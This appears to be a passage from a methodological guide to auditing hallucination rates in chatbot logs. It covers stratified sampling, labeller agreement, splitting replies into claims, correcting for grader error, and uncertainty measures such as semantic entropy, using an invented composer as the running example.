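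The source of the prompts can change the kinds of error as well as the rate. In *K-FinHallu*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions from the paper's test set, and an automated judge classed 282 of their 808 replies as hallucinations. Of those, 189 were refusals to answer when the evidence was available. In the Korean financial chatbot described earlier, only 11 of the 224 confirmed hallucinations were such refusals. The models and the judges differed too, so the prompts may not account for the whole gap. Still, a developer who had seen only the test set would probably have focused on these refusals, which were a small share of the chatbot's hallucinations.

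### Why users rarely flag a fluent error

Users can flag only the errors they notice, so flagged conversations are likely to miss many composite answers. Someone who asks for Tarvisi's birthplace probably doesn't know it, and nothing about "Bergamo" looks wrong. Errors like a reply in the wrong language are much easier to notice.

Fluent writing can also keep users from flagging wrong answers. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes a study by the university's communication scientists in which users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The study didn't measure flags, but users who are satisfied with an answer have little reason to report it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a similar result from Penn State, where people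 were more likely to trust a more conversational chatbot, even when its information was wrong.

Whether an error gets flagged also depends on who is asking. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave people access to fact-checking tools and found that some always checked the chatbot's answers while others never did. A topic that attracts people who never check could have a high error rate but very few flags.

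Suppose a hypothetical log of 1,000 replies contains 50 obvious errors and 50 fluent composites. If users flag 20% of the obvious errors and 2% of the composites, the auditor receives ten flagged obvious errors and one flagged composite. Composites make up half of the errors in the log but only 9% of the flags. Collecting more flags won't correct this, because a log ten times as large would have the same proportions. The auditor can correct it only by checking some replies that nobody flagged.

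### What to record for each output

Besides the fields described earlier, each sampled record needs its source, a coded account identifier and the auditor's labels. For the Tarvisi question, a record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source and date | Random draw from live traffic, 12 November 2026 |
| Account and conversation | Coded identifiers that don't reveal the user |
| Prompt | The question, any earlier messages and any hidden instructions |
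| Model version | The exact dated version, with the product it ran in |
| Settings | Temperature 1, low reasoning effort |
| Search | Available but not used |
| Supplied documents | None |
| Output | The full reply, with token probabilities if available |
| Task type and rarity | Recall of specifics, rare |
| Group's share of traffic | 5% |

One product name can cover more than one model. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, its coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version under the same name. ChatGPT users on the Plus and Pro plans also got a slider that sets the model's effort on each reply. Outputs logged only as "GPT-5.6 Sol" could therefore come from two models at several levels of effort. OpenAI runs its own safety tests at the lowest effort level, because that is how most people use the models, and its capability tests at the highest.

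Each sampled output needs one entry for whether the model could search and another for whether it did. A model that could have looked up Tarvisi but didn't was answering from memory, so an audit of what models remember should group its reply with those from models that had no search.

It is sensible to use the account identifier to take at most one reply per account, so that no single user dominates the sample. This limit is not enough for a network of accounts, such as the automated one Tamkin and colleagues describe, which used Claude to write spam for search engines. An auditor would learn little more from hundreds of nearly identical requests than from one, and so would also have to remove near-duplicate prompts.

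### Removing personal data

Chats contain names, illnesses and business plans, so the auditor should remove personal data before labellers see the log. In an audit of rare facts, this can remove details the auditor needs, because no one can check an answer to "Where was Anselmo Tarvisi born?" without the name. An automatic filter is likely to mistake an obscure composer for a private person, because both have unfamiliar names.

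As a compromise, the auditor can keep the names of people who appear in published reference works and drop prompts about anyone else. The auditor should record how many prompts were dropped from each group. Questions about obscure people will seem rarer than they are if the filter removes 40% of them and 2% of the rest.

Another approach is to have software summarise the log so that no analyst reads the conversations. Anthropic's Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, works this way. As Tamkin and colleagues describe it, a model first answers the same question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. The system converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups nearby embeddings into clusters. Another model then reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and summary. Finally, the system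 sorts thousands of small clusters into a few dozen broad categories.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model leaves private details out of its answer about each conversation, the system discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, the model that summarises clusters also leaves out private details, and a last model removes any summary that still contains them. Tamkin and colleagues found no clusters with private data in a test on 5,000 conversations, but *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) has since shown that layered protections of this kind can still leak personal details. The system in *Urania* (2025) instead guarantees *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the published result. In its 2026 pilot, Anthropic also had people review every cluster before sharing it.

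In an audit, Clio is most useful for estimating each task type's share of traffic. In a million Claude.ai conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found that web and mobile app development made up more than 10%, while writing, research and education categories each made up between 6% and 10%. Clio's clusters describe what people asked for but not whether the replies were true, so the auditor still needs individual replies to check. The minimum cluster size also removes small groups, so questions from a handful of people about forgotten composers could be missing from the results.

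### Defining task types

Task types should separate prompts that depend on the model's memory for details from those that don't. Six are enough for most logs:

| Task type | What the user wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of specifics | A name, date, citation, figure or software parameter that the prompt doesn't supply | Who taught Anselmo Tarvisi? |
| Explanation | An account of how or why something works | How does a cabaletta differ from a cavatina? |
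| Code | A working program or a repair to one | Write a script that sorts my recordings by composer |
| Work on supplied text | A summary of a document, or an answer found in it | Summarise this programme note |
| Creative work | Something invented | Write a comic duet for two rival tenors |
| Other | Translation, arithmetic, advice and so on | Translate this aria |

For prompts in the first group, it helps to record which kind of detail the user wanted, because an invented citation and a wrong date need different checks.

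Many prompts fit more than one type. A request for a programme note about Tarvisi looks like creative work, but the note would be useless with the wrong dates and teacher. A reasonable rule is to put a prompt under recall whenever a good reply must contain specific facts that the prompt doesn't supply. Code needs an exception, since writing nearly any program requires recalling function names. A request for a whole script can stay under code, while "Which parameter sets the timeout?" goes under recall. Other rules would also work if the auditor writes them down and doesn't change them halfway through.

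The task label describes the prompt rather than the reply. A model asked to explain how Italian opera changed in the 1820s might mention Tarvisi's debut unprompted and get the year wrong. That error belongs in the explanation group because the user wanted an explanation. Counting it as recall would understate the error rate for explanations.

### Adding a label for rarity

A second label records how rare the requested information is. The task type "recall of specifics" includes both Verdi's birthplace and Tarvisi's, and a model may get nearly all questions like the first right and nearly all questions like the second wrong. If the auditor counts them together, the error rate will mostly depend on how many of each the log happens to contain.

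The labeller can estimate how rare a fact is by searching the web for a fixed time and counting the independent sources that state it. The label could be "common" for many sources, "rare" for a few, and "none found" for zero. The cut-offs are arbitrary, and web pages are only a rough guide to what was in a model's training data, but the search at least measures the rarity of the fact rather than the fame of the person it describes.

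"None found" should be a separate label because it covers both unpublished facts and people or papers that don't exist. Specific answers to these prompts can't be confirmed, so the best response is usually to abstain or question the premise. For explanations and code, the same labels can describe the concept or software library. Most creative prompts don't need a label.

The labellers should see only the prompts. If they know an answer was wrong, they may be more inclined to call the fact rare, which would bias the data toward the expected result. Suppose 100 recall prompts are divided equally between common and rare facts, and the model gets ten wrong in each half. If labellers who have seen the results move four of the wrong answers from common to rare, the error rate becomes 14 out of 54 (26%) for rare facts and 6 out of 46 (13%) for common ones. The model then seems to be wrong twice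 as often on rare facts, although the error rate was originally 20% for both.

### Checking that labellers agree

At least two people should independently label some of the same prompts. In *K-FinHallu*, four annotators each rated 30 of 40 sampled items, with three ratings per item. A pilot like this shows which rules people interpret differently, so the auditor can fix those rules before labelling the rest.

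The percentage of matching labels can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two people label 100 prompts with these results:

| | Second labeller: rare | Second labeller: not rare |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: rare | 2 | 3 |
| First labeller: not rare | 3 | 92 |

They agree on 94% of the prompts. But each called only 5% of prompts rare, so two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the labellers achieved:

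$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} = 0.37$$

*K-FinHallu* uses a different measure, *Gwet's AC1*, because kappa can be low even when agreement is high if nearly all the items belong in one category. AC1 estimates chance agreement in another way. For two labels, it uses $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where π is the average share of items given one of them. Here that is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.095, and the result is

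$$\text{AC1} = \frac{0.94 - 0.095}{1 - 0.095} = 0.93$$

The same table therefore gives 0.37 or 0.93, depending on the measure. The lower figure is the more useful warning for this audit, because the two labellers agreed on only two of the eight prompts that at least one of them called rare. Their sets of "rare" prompts would have little in common. Whichever measure the auditor reports, they should include plenty of likely rare prompts in the pilot and publish the full table.

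A language model can do the first round of labelling cheaply. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. On 19,476 synthetic chats, Clio chose the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is accurate enough to estimate broad shares, but it can produce too many false matches when the group is rare. Suppose 200 of 4,000 prompts ask for rare facts, and a model labels each kind of prompt correctly 94% of the time. It will find 188 of the 200, but it will also mislabel 228 of the other 3,800 as rare. More than half of the prompts labelled "rare" would be mistakes, so a person should confirm the label before a prompt enters the sample.

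### How many outputs to sample

Suppose 5% of prompts ask for rare facts. A random sample of 200 replies will contain about 10 answers to such prompts, but it could easily contain only 5 or as many as 15. If 3 of 10 answers are wrong, the estimated error rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 60%.

In *stratified sampling*, the auditor divides the log by task type into groups, called *strata*, and draws a separate random sample from each. With 200 replies from every stratum, the auditor can estimate each error rate with similar precision, however common the stratum is. To find 200 prompts of a type that makes up 5% of traffic, the auditor has to label about 4,000 random prompts, but only has to do the slow work of fact-checking for the sampled replies. The auditor can also use the 4,000 labels to estimate each stratum's share of traffic.

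Much rarer groups need a different approach. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and only about 0.01% asked the model whom or what to vote for. An auditor who wanted 200 requests for voting advice would need to search about two million conversations. Writing the prompts by hand would be far more practical, but they might not resemble the ones users write.

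Even 200 replies leave some uncertainty. A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a method that produces a range containing the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The *Wilson interval* works well for small error rates. If $\hat p$ is the share of errors in a sample of *n* replies, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

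For six errors in 200, $\hat p$ is 3% and the Wilson interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. It extends further above 3% than below because the rate can't be negative. The simpler textbook formula gives 0.6% to 5.4%. If the sample of 200 has no errors, the textbook interval is 0% to 0%, which implies that the model never fails, while the Wilson interval has an upper limit of 1.9%.

### Combining the groups

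A stratified sample contains far more rare-fact prompts than real traffic does, so the auditor has to *reweight* the results before giving an overall error rate. Each stratum's error rate is multiplied by its share of traffic, and the products are added:

$$\text{overall rate} = \sum_h W_h\, p_h$$

where $W_h$ is the share of traffic in stratum *h* and $p_h$ is its error rate. Here is a made-up example with only two strata:

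| Stratum | Share of traffic | Replies checked | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | 5% | 200 | 60 | 30% | 24–37% |
| Everything else | 95% | 200 | 6 | 3% | 1.4–6.4% |

The overall error rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 3%, or about 4.4%. Dividing the 66 errors by the 400 replies would give 16.5%, nearly four times as high.

Equal samples are good for comparing strata but slightly worse for estimating the overall rate. In this example, the overall estimate has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, compared with about 2.0 for a plain random sample of 400. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the larger stratum, where each sampled reply represents many more in the log. An auditor who mainly wants the overall figure should check more of those replies.

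The calculation also assumes that the replies are independent, which is why it helps to take one per account. Claims within a reply are not independent, since one wrong detail makes others more likely. If each of 200 replies contains ten claims, the auditor has 2,000 claims but less information than 2,000 separate replies would give. A standard correction divides the number of claims by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

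where *m* is the number of claims per reply and ρ measures how strongly errors in the same reply go together, from 0 for no connection to 1 if all the claims are right or wrong together. With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so the 2,000 claims are worth about 714 independent ones.

### Checking in two stages

Expert checking is expensive, so auditors often use a quick screen first and send only suspicious replies to experts. The Korean financial chatbot in *K-FinHallu* went through this process. Human assessors read 2,265 answers and flagged 960 as errors of some kind. Experts inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, or 51.6%. Applying that share to all 960 flags gives an estimated hallucination rate of

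$$\frac{960}{2{,}265} \times \frac{224}{434} = 21.9\%$$

This estimate assumes that the 434 inspected answers were typical of the flagged ones. That is reasonable if they were chosen at random, but if the experts started with the most suspicious cases, the other 526 would contain fewer hallucinations than estimated. Hallucinations among the flagged answers must make up between 9.9% of all answers, if none of those 526 was a hallucination, and 33.1%, if they all were.

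The estimate also counts the 1,305 unflagged answers as free of hallucinations. This assumption is more worrying for composite answers, because a quick reader is most likely to miss fluent errors. An auditor can test it by sending a random sample of unflagged answers to the same experts. If they found six hallucinations in 200, the estimated total would rise from 21.9% to 23.6%. The Wilson interval for six in 200 would give a range of 22.7% to 25.6% for the total, even if the figure for flagged answers were exact.

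The 21.9% also includes cases that are not confident errors. Of the 224 confirmed cases, 73 were fabricated details, and 65 were answers given when the retrieved documents lacked the necessary evidence. Another 45 contradicted the documents or the earlier conversation, 22 of them by getting a number wrong. *K-FinHallu* counts the 11 refusals described earlier as hallucinations, although a refusal gives no false answer. Leaving them out lowers the estimate to 20.8%.

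## Checking the answers and grading their confidence

A grader, either a person or another model, splits each sampled reply into separate claims and checks each one against an independent source. The grader then labels whether the claim is true and how confidently it is worded. If a claim is false, the grader also records which subject its details actually belong to.

### Splitting a reply into claims

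The answer about Anselmo Tarvisi is a single sentence, but it makes seven claims, and some could be true while others are false. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, used a small Llama model to split replies into separate claims in five steps. The model breaks each sentence into single statements, replaces pronouns and partial names with full ones, restores any dates, causes or comparisons lost in the split, adds background that the statement assumes, and checks that someone could verify the result. It produced 1,913 usable claims from 170 replies, or about 11 per reply.

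Full names are especially important when checking composite answers, because parts of these answers are often true of something else. "The composer studied with Vincenzo Lavigna" is true of Verdi, so a grader who sees only that statement may pass it even if the answer is about another composer. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) therefore require every claim to name its subject and state one fact. They also tell the splitter to skip hedged statements. An auditor who wants to count hedged errors should drop that instruction.

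The error rate depends on how finely the grader splits an answer into claims. If the Tarvisi answer is split into seven claims, five are false, an error rate of 71%. If the grader counts Tarvisi's year and place of birth as one claim, and the date and place of the premiere as another, three of five claims are false, or 60%. Either split is acceptable, but an auditor comparing two models should split both models' answers the same way.

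### Looking up each claim

The search should start from the subject's name alone, as Saeed and Razniewski's does, so that the answer can't influence which evidence turns up. A search that also includes "Bergamo" and "Lavigna" would favour pages about Donizetti and Verdi. Niwa and colleagues fixed a list of acceptable websites before searching. They also gave every claim a reference date, since a claim about who runs a company can become false within a month. In a log audit, the natural reference date is the day of the reply.

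A claim is *true* if a source states or directly implies it, *false* if a source contradicts it, and *unverifiable* otherwise:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Where the detail belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarvisi was an Italian opera composer | Local history agrees | True | Tarvisi |
| Tarvisi was born in Bergamo | Local history: Udine | False | Donizetti |
| Tarvisi was born in 1792 | Local history: 1803 | False | Rossini and many others |
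| Tarvisi studied with Vincenzo Lavigna | Local history: the cathedral organist | Unverifiable | Verdi |
| Tarvisi's first opera was *Adelson e Salvini* | Local history: a one-act farce | False | Bellini |
| *Adelson e Salvini* opened in Mantua | Works on Bellini: Naples | False | Nowhere |
| *Adelson e Salvini* opened in 1819 | Works on Bellini: 1825 | False | Nowhere |

The claim about Lavigna is false in this invented case, but a strict grader can't show that, because the local history names one teacher and a composer can have two. Saeed and Razniewski explicitly tell their grading model not to treat a claim as contradicted just because the source doesn't mention it, which is a mistake a careless grader makes. Their software still changed 2.3% of the "false" verdicts to "unverifiable" because the grader's explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention".

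### Labelling the wording

The grader labels a claim *confident* if the reply states it without qualification and *hedged* if the reply marks it as uncertain. Each claim needs its own label because a reply can mix the two, as in "He was possibly born in Bergamo, and he studied with Lavigna," where only the birthplace is hedged. A general notice that the assistant can make mistakes shouldn't count as a hedge, since it appears whether or not the model is likely to be right.

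An *abstaining* reply contains no claim to check, so the grader records that label for the question. The grader has to read the whole reply before labeling it, because Kazei found that some replies open with a refusal and then answer anyway.

A confident error is a false claim worded confidently. The Tarvisi answer contains five. Its claim about Lavigna is confident but unverifiable, so it is counted separately.

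It also helps to mark which claims answer the question and which are asides. Niwa and colleagues found that only 25% of claims directly answered the question. Among the claims that annotators could judge true or false, about 22% of each group were false, but all six models tested as fact-checkers were less accurate on the direct answers. An automatic grader may therefore be less accurate on the claims that matter most to the user.

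### When to call an error composite

A false answer is composite if at least two of its parts can be traced to different real things. The Tarvisi answer is composite because its birthplace matches Donizetti's and its opera is by Bellini. True details can count too, so an invented reference that joins one paper's title to another paper's authors is composite even if the title is the one the user wanted.

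The test must exclude details that the user supplied, because otherwise every wrong name would make a composite. By this rule, the answer about Andrej Karpathy was a composite only in a loose sense, since the user had supplied his name and the model added only a paper title. Matches must also be distinctive. A match on 1792 is weak evidence because almost any year is the birth year of some composer. A match on an opera's title is stronger evidence because a randomly invented title would hardly ever match a real one.

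An auditor can estimate how many matches are coincidences by replacing the wrong details in some answers with random ones of the same type and asking the grader to trace those as well. If the grader finds a "source" for 30% of the random cities and 35% of the model's cities, the matches for the model's cities are weak evidence of blending.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* sorts 59 distinct hallucinations by type. Twenty-five were wrong numerical thresholds, and only six cited a guideline for something it doesn't contain. The paper attributes most of the errors that remained to values from an older guideline, an adjacent threshold or a neighbouring class of patient. A recommendation that joins the right drug to the threshold for a different group of patients would count as a composite, but a threshold from an older edition would count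 as outdated knowledge.

### Rates per claim and per reply

If a reply contains *n* claims and each has an independent probability *p* of being wrong, the probability that the reply contains at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With ten claims and an error rate of 5% per claim, that is 40%. The rate per reply is therefore usually higher, but published figures can differ for other reasons as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing enabled. OpenAI gave these results for two versions of GPT-5 and two older models:

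| Model | Wrong claims | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

These figures imply that o3 made about 8.8 claims per reply. The reported share of replies with errors is 22.0%, but it would be about 70% if errors were independent. One reason for the gap is that the rate per claim includes minor errors, whereas the rate per reply includes only major ones. Errors probably also cluster in the same replies, as they do in composites. The published figures don't show how much each effect contributes.

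The measured improvement also depends on whether claims or replies are counted. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main had a 26% lower rate of wrong claims and 44% fewer replies with a major error. Test settings can matter too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that, with maximum reasoning effort and search, the model gave 30% fewer replies with errors than GPT-5.1 Thinking. The GPT-5.2 system card describes the model as on par with or slightly better than its predecessors on prompts representative of ChatGPT use. An audit should report error rates for both claims and replies and state which errors each rate counts.

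### How graders go wrong

OpenAI used a model with web access to grade those replies, and people who checked the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the model tended to spot errors better than the people did. Human labels are therefore an imperfect standard, but auditors usually don't have a better one.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, from November 2026, examines a grader's mistakes in unusual detail. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against guideline passages, using four search set-ups and three runs. Only 284 of the checker's 606 flags were true hallucinations, and 235 were its own mistakes. Counting every flag as a hallucination would give about twice as many as the checker had actually caught.

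The checker also missed errors. A physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five wrong. A second model had disputed 11 of the 100, including three of the five wrong ones. After reweighting, the estimated error rate among accepted claims was 3.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. At that rate, about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, which is more than the checker caught.

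On these figures, the checker flagged only about 2% of correct claims. Many of its flags were still wrong because correct claims outnumbered false ones by about 19 to one. The correct claims it flagged nearly offset the false ones it missed, so it flagged 4.1% of the claims it either flagged or accepted, compared with an estimated true error rate of about 5%. An overall error rate can therefore be roughly right even when half the flags are wrong, but those flags would be a poor guide to which topics cause errors.

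Repeating the check finds more errors. A single run caught 36–41% of the 59 distinct hallucinations, and three runs together caught 71–80%. These percentages exclude hallucinations that the checker never flagged.

A second grader is only a limited safeguard. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, confirmed 82% of the true hallucinations, but it also agreed with 113 of the checker's 235 mistaken flags. Cohen's kappa between the two models was 0.51. GPT-5.4 had written the original answers, so it may have shared some of their errors. The physician's verdicts are also limited because no second clinician checked them.

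Many grading errors happen after the search has found the evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tested an automatic fact-checker on document collections chosen to contain the evidence. The checker made 62 errors on claims for which evidence existed, and in 56 of them it had all the evidence. Its most common mistake was to return a verdict that there wasn't enough information to decide. In real searches, a checker would also sometimes fail to find the evidence.

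### Correcting the observed rate

If the auditor knows how often the grader errs, it is possible to correct the overall rate. *Sensitivity* is the share of false claims that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of true claims that it passes. If π is the true share of false claims, the observed share of flags is

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity}\times\pi + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)$$

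Solving for π gives

$$\pi = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that grade answers. That version estimates the share of correct answers, so sensitivity and specificity swap places.

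Suppose a grader flags 12% of 1,000 claims, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.12+0.95-1}{0.85+0.95-1}=\frac{0.07}{0.80}=8.75\%$$

or about 8.8%. In whole numbers, about 88 claims are false and the grader catches 74 of them. It also flags 46 of the 912 true claims, which brings the total to 120. The uncorrected rate is too high here, but with this grader it would be too low if more than 25% of claims were false.

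The auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people check some claims that the model has also graded. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty in those estimates. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\pi^2\,\dfrac{s_e(1-s_e)}{m_F}+(1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{s_p(1-s_p)}{m_T}}{(s_e+s_p-1)^2}$$

where *p* is the observed rate among *n* claims, $s_e$ and $s_p$ are sensitivity and specificity, and $m_F$ and $m_T$ are the numbers of false and true claims that people checked. With 100 of each, the example has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. (An adjustment for small samples that Lee and colleagues recommend gives 2% to 14%.)

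About three-quarters of that variance comes from the estimate of specificity, because most claims are true and a small error in specificity affects every true claim. Checking 160 true claims and 40 false ones would cut the margin to 4.8 points for the same amount of work. Lee and colleagues suggest finding the best split with a small pilot of perhaps ten claims of each kind.

The correction helps little when the grader is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.95, the denominator is 0.15, so each percentage point of error in the observed rate becomes nearly seven points in the corrected rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a grader, which caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect in agents that handle transactions. On one dataset it flagged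 nothing, and no formula can recover the true rate from that result.

The grader must also be equally accurate on all the claims that the auditor corrects together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on a model's judgements of 65,704 pairs of items from scientific reviews. The human-checked sample had no pairs in which people wrote both reviews, so the paper had to assume that the model was as accurate on those pairs as on the ones in the sample.

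In an audit of rare facts, that assumption could produce a false result. Suppose 10% of claims are false for both common and rare facts, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.85 for both. If its specificity is 0.95 on common facts and 0.85 on rare ones, it will flag 13% of the common claims and 22% of the rare ones. The model would seem much worse at rare facts, even though its error rate is the same for both. The auditor should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each group.

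### Why rare facts are the hardest to grade

A grader can easily check Verdi's birthplace in dozens of places, but Tarvisi's is in one local history that may not be online. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski had gpt-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. It started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and then wrote about the subjects linked in each new article, which became more obscure as it went on. Another model checked a sample against Wikipedia:

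| Distance from the first article | Subjects with a Wikipedia page | Claims supported | Claims refuted | Claims unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 link | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 links | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 links | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The last three columns cover only subjects that have a Wikipedia page, and the first row covers just ten articles. The data don't establish Saeed and Razniewski's conclusion that the model doesn't produce more falsehoods about obscure subjects and that the checker simply can't verify what the model gets right. At six links, the share of false claims could be anywhere from 1%, if every unverifiable claim is true, to 44%, if every one is false. Models tend to fabricate more about rare subjects, so assuming that most of the unverifiable claims are true would be risky.

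Finding pages about a subject doesn't guarantee an answer either. Niwa and colleagues had three professional annotators check every claim, which cost about $7.50 per claim. All but two of the 1,913 claims had at least one page to consult, but the annotators could not settle 29.2% of them.

"False" is also the verdict that people and grading models agree on least. A human annotator accepted 94% of the *LLMpedia* grader's "unverifiable" verdicts based on Wikipedia, but only 82% of its "false" ones. When the evidence came from other websites, the annotator accepted seven of ten "false" verdicts. The samples are small and there was only one annotator, but the results fit the problem with Lavigna. When a source has little detail, it is hard to tell whether it contradicts a claim or just leaves it out.

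An auditor who can't verify some claims should report them separately and have a specialist check a random sample. If the auditor can't verify 80 of 200 claims, and a music historian with access to the right library finds that eight of a random 20 of those are false, about 32 of the 80 are probably false. Leaving out the 80 claims would hide errors in the part of the log where composites are most likely.

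### Asking the same question ten times

Labels for how confident an answer sounds don't show how much probability the model gave it. If the log has no token probabilities, the auditor can send the same prompt to the same model version ten times and compare the replies. This only works with the temperature above zero, because otherwise the replies will all be the same.

Ten replies give only a rough estimate. Under the earlier probabilities for Tarvisi's birthplace, each reply has a 57% chance of giving Bergamo, so ten replies will usually give it three to eight times. Asking ten times in one afternoon can also miss changes over longer periods. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, and found clear failures of consistency in a few cases.

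*Semantic entropy* turns the variation into a single number. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes it, a language model first groups the replies by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. "Bergamo" and "He was born in Bergamo" therefore count as one answer. If $p_k$ is the share of replies in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

If six of ten replies name Bergamo, three name Naples and one names Udine, the entropy *H* is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten were different. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

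Researchers often judge such measures by their *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of right answers flagged, at every cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. Suppose three wrong answers have entropies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0, and two right answers have 0.3 and 0. Of the six pairs, the wrong answer scores higher in four and ties in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A perfect measure scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

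### When the same wrong answer keeps coming back

Repeated sampling can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Huang and colleagues resampled confident errors ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and report that 68.4% repeated the identical wrong answer. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 in base models but 0.51 in post-trained ones, barely better than guessing.

Raising the temperature to 1.0 cut the repetition to 44.1% in Mistral-7B, but the right answer then appeared only 12.4% of the time, so most of the added variety was in the wrong answers.

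Some of this repetition follows from how the researchers chose the errors. They selected answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95, and such answers tend to come up again. They also used nucleus sampling with a cutoff of 0.90, which leaves only one option whenever the top token has a probability of 0.90 or more. The result therefore applies to high-probability errors and is much weaker evidence about errors in general.

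Other hallucinations vary more. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. About 12% of all its hallucinations were identical across all ten samples. The two findings are compatible because only about 11% of the post-trained Mistral-7B's errors were confident. If 68.4% of those repeated, they would make up about 7% of all its errors.

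*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that, across nine Qwen and Llama models, the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2 in 16–47% of wrong outputs. An answer with a probability of 0.2 has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten samples. The paper also notes that the researchers who developed semantic entropy treated confidently wrong answers as a separate problem.

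Disagreement between samples is good evidence of uncertainty, but agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. When all ten replies agree, it is better to reword the question, as Kim and colleagues propose, than to sample ten more.

### Token probabilities and self-reported confidence

Huang and colleagues also compared several measures on 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of two post-trained models. All 2,000 answers had an average token probability of at least 0.95, which makes this a hard test:

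| Measure | AUROC, Mistral-7B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Average token probability | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Entropy of the model's final probabilities | 0.686 | 0.732 |

The last measure is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which reflects the alternative tokens as well as the most likely one. Average token probability did nearly as well, and both did better than resampling while needing only one reply. Neither is reliable enough to replace fact-checking. Discarding the least certain fifth of high-probability answers raised the share of correct answers from 74.6% to only 77.7% for Mistral-7B, and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B.

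Asking the model how sure it is needs no special access, but the results are mixed. Huang and colleagues told small models to answer "I do not know" if they were not completely confident. In the test they highlight, this removed only 5.6% of confident errors, along with about a third of the answers the model had previously got right. Asking a model to review its own answer removed 4.9% of confident errors, and one model kept only 1.9% of its right answers after the review.

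Saeed and Razniewski had gpt-5-mini attach a numerical confidence score to each person, place or other subject that it linked in an article, and they dropped subjects that scored below 0.75. The share of checkable claims that were true barely changed, from 94.7% to 94.5%. This is only an indirect test, because the model scored the linked subjects and not the claims.

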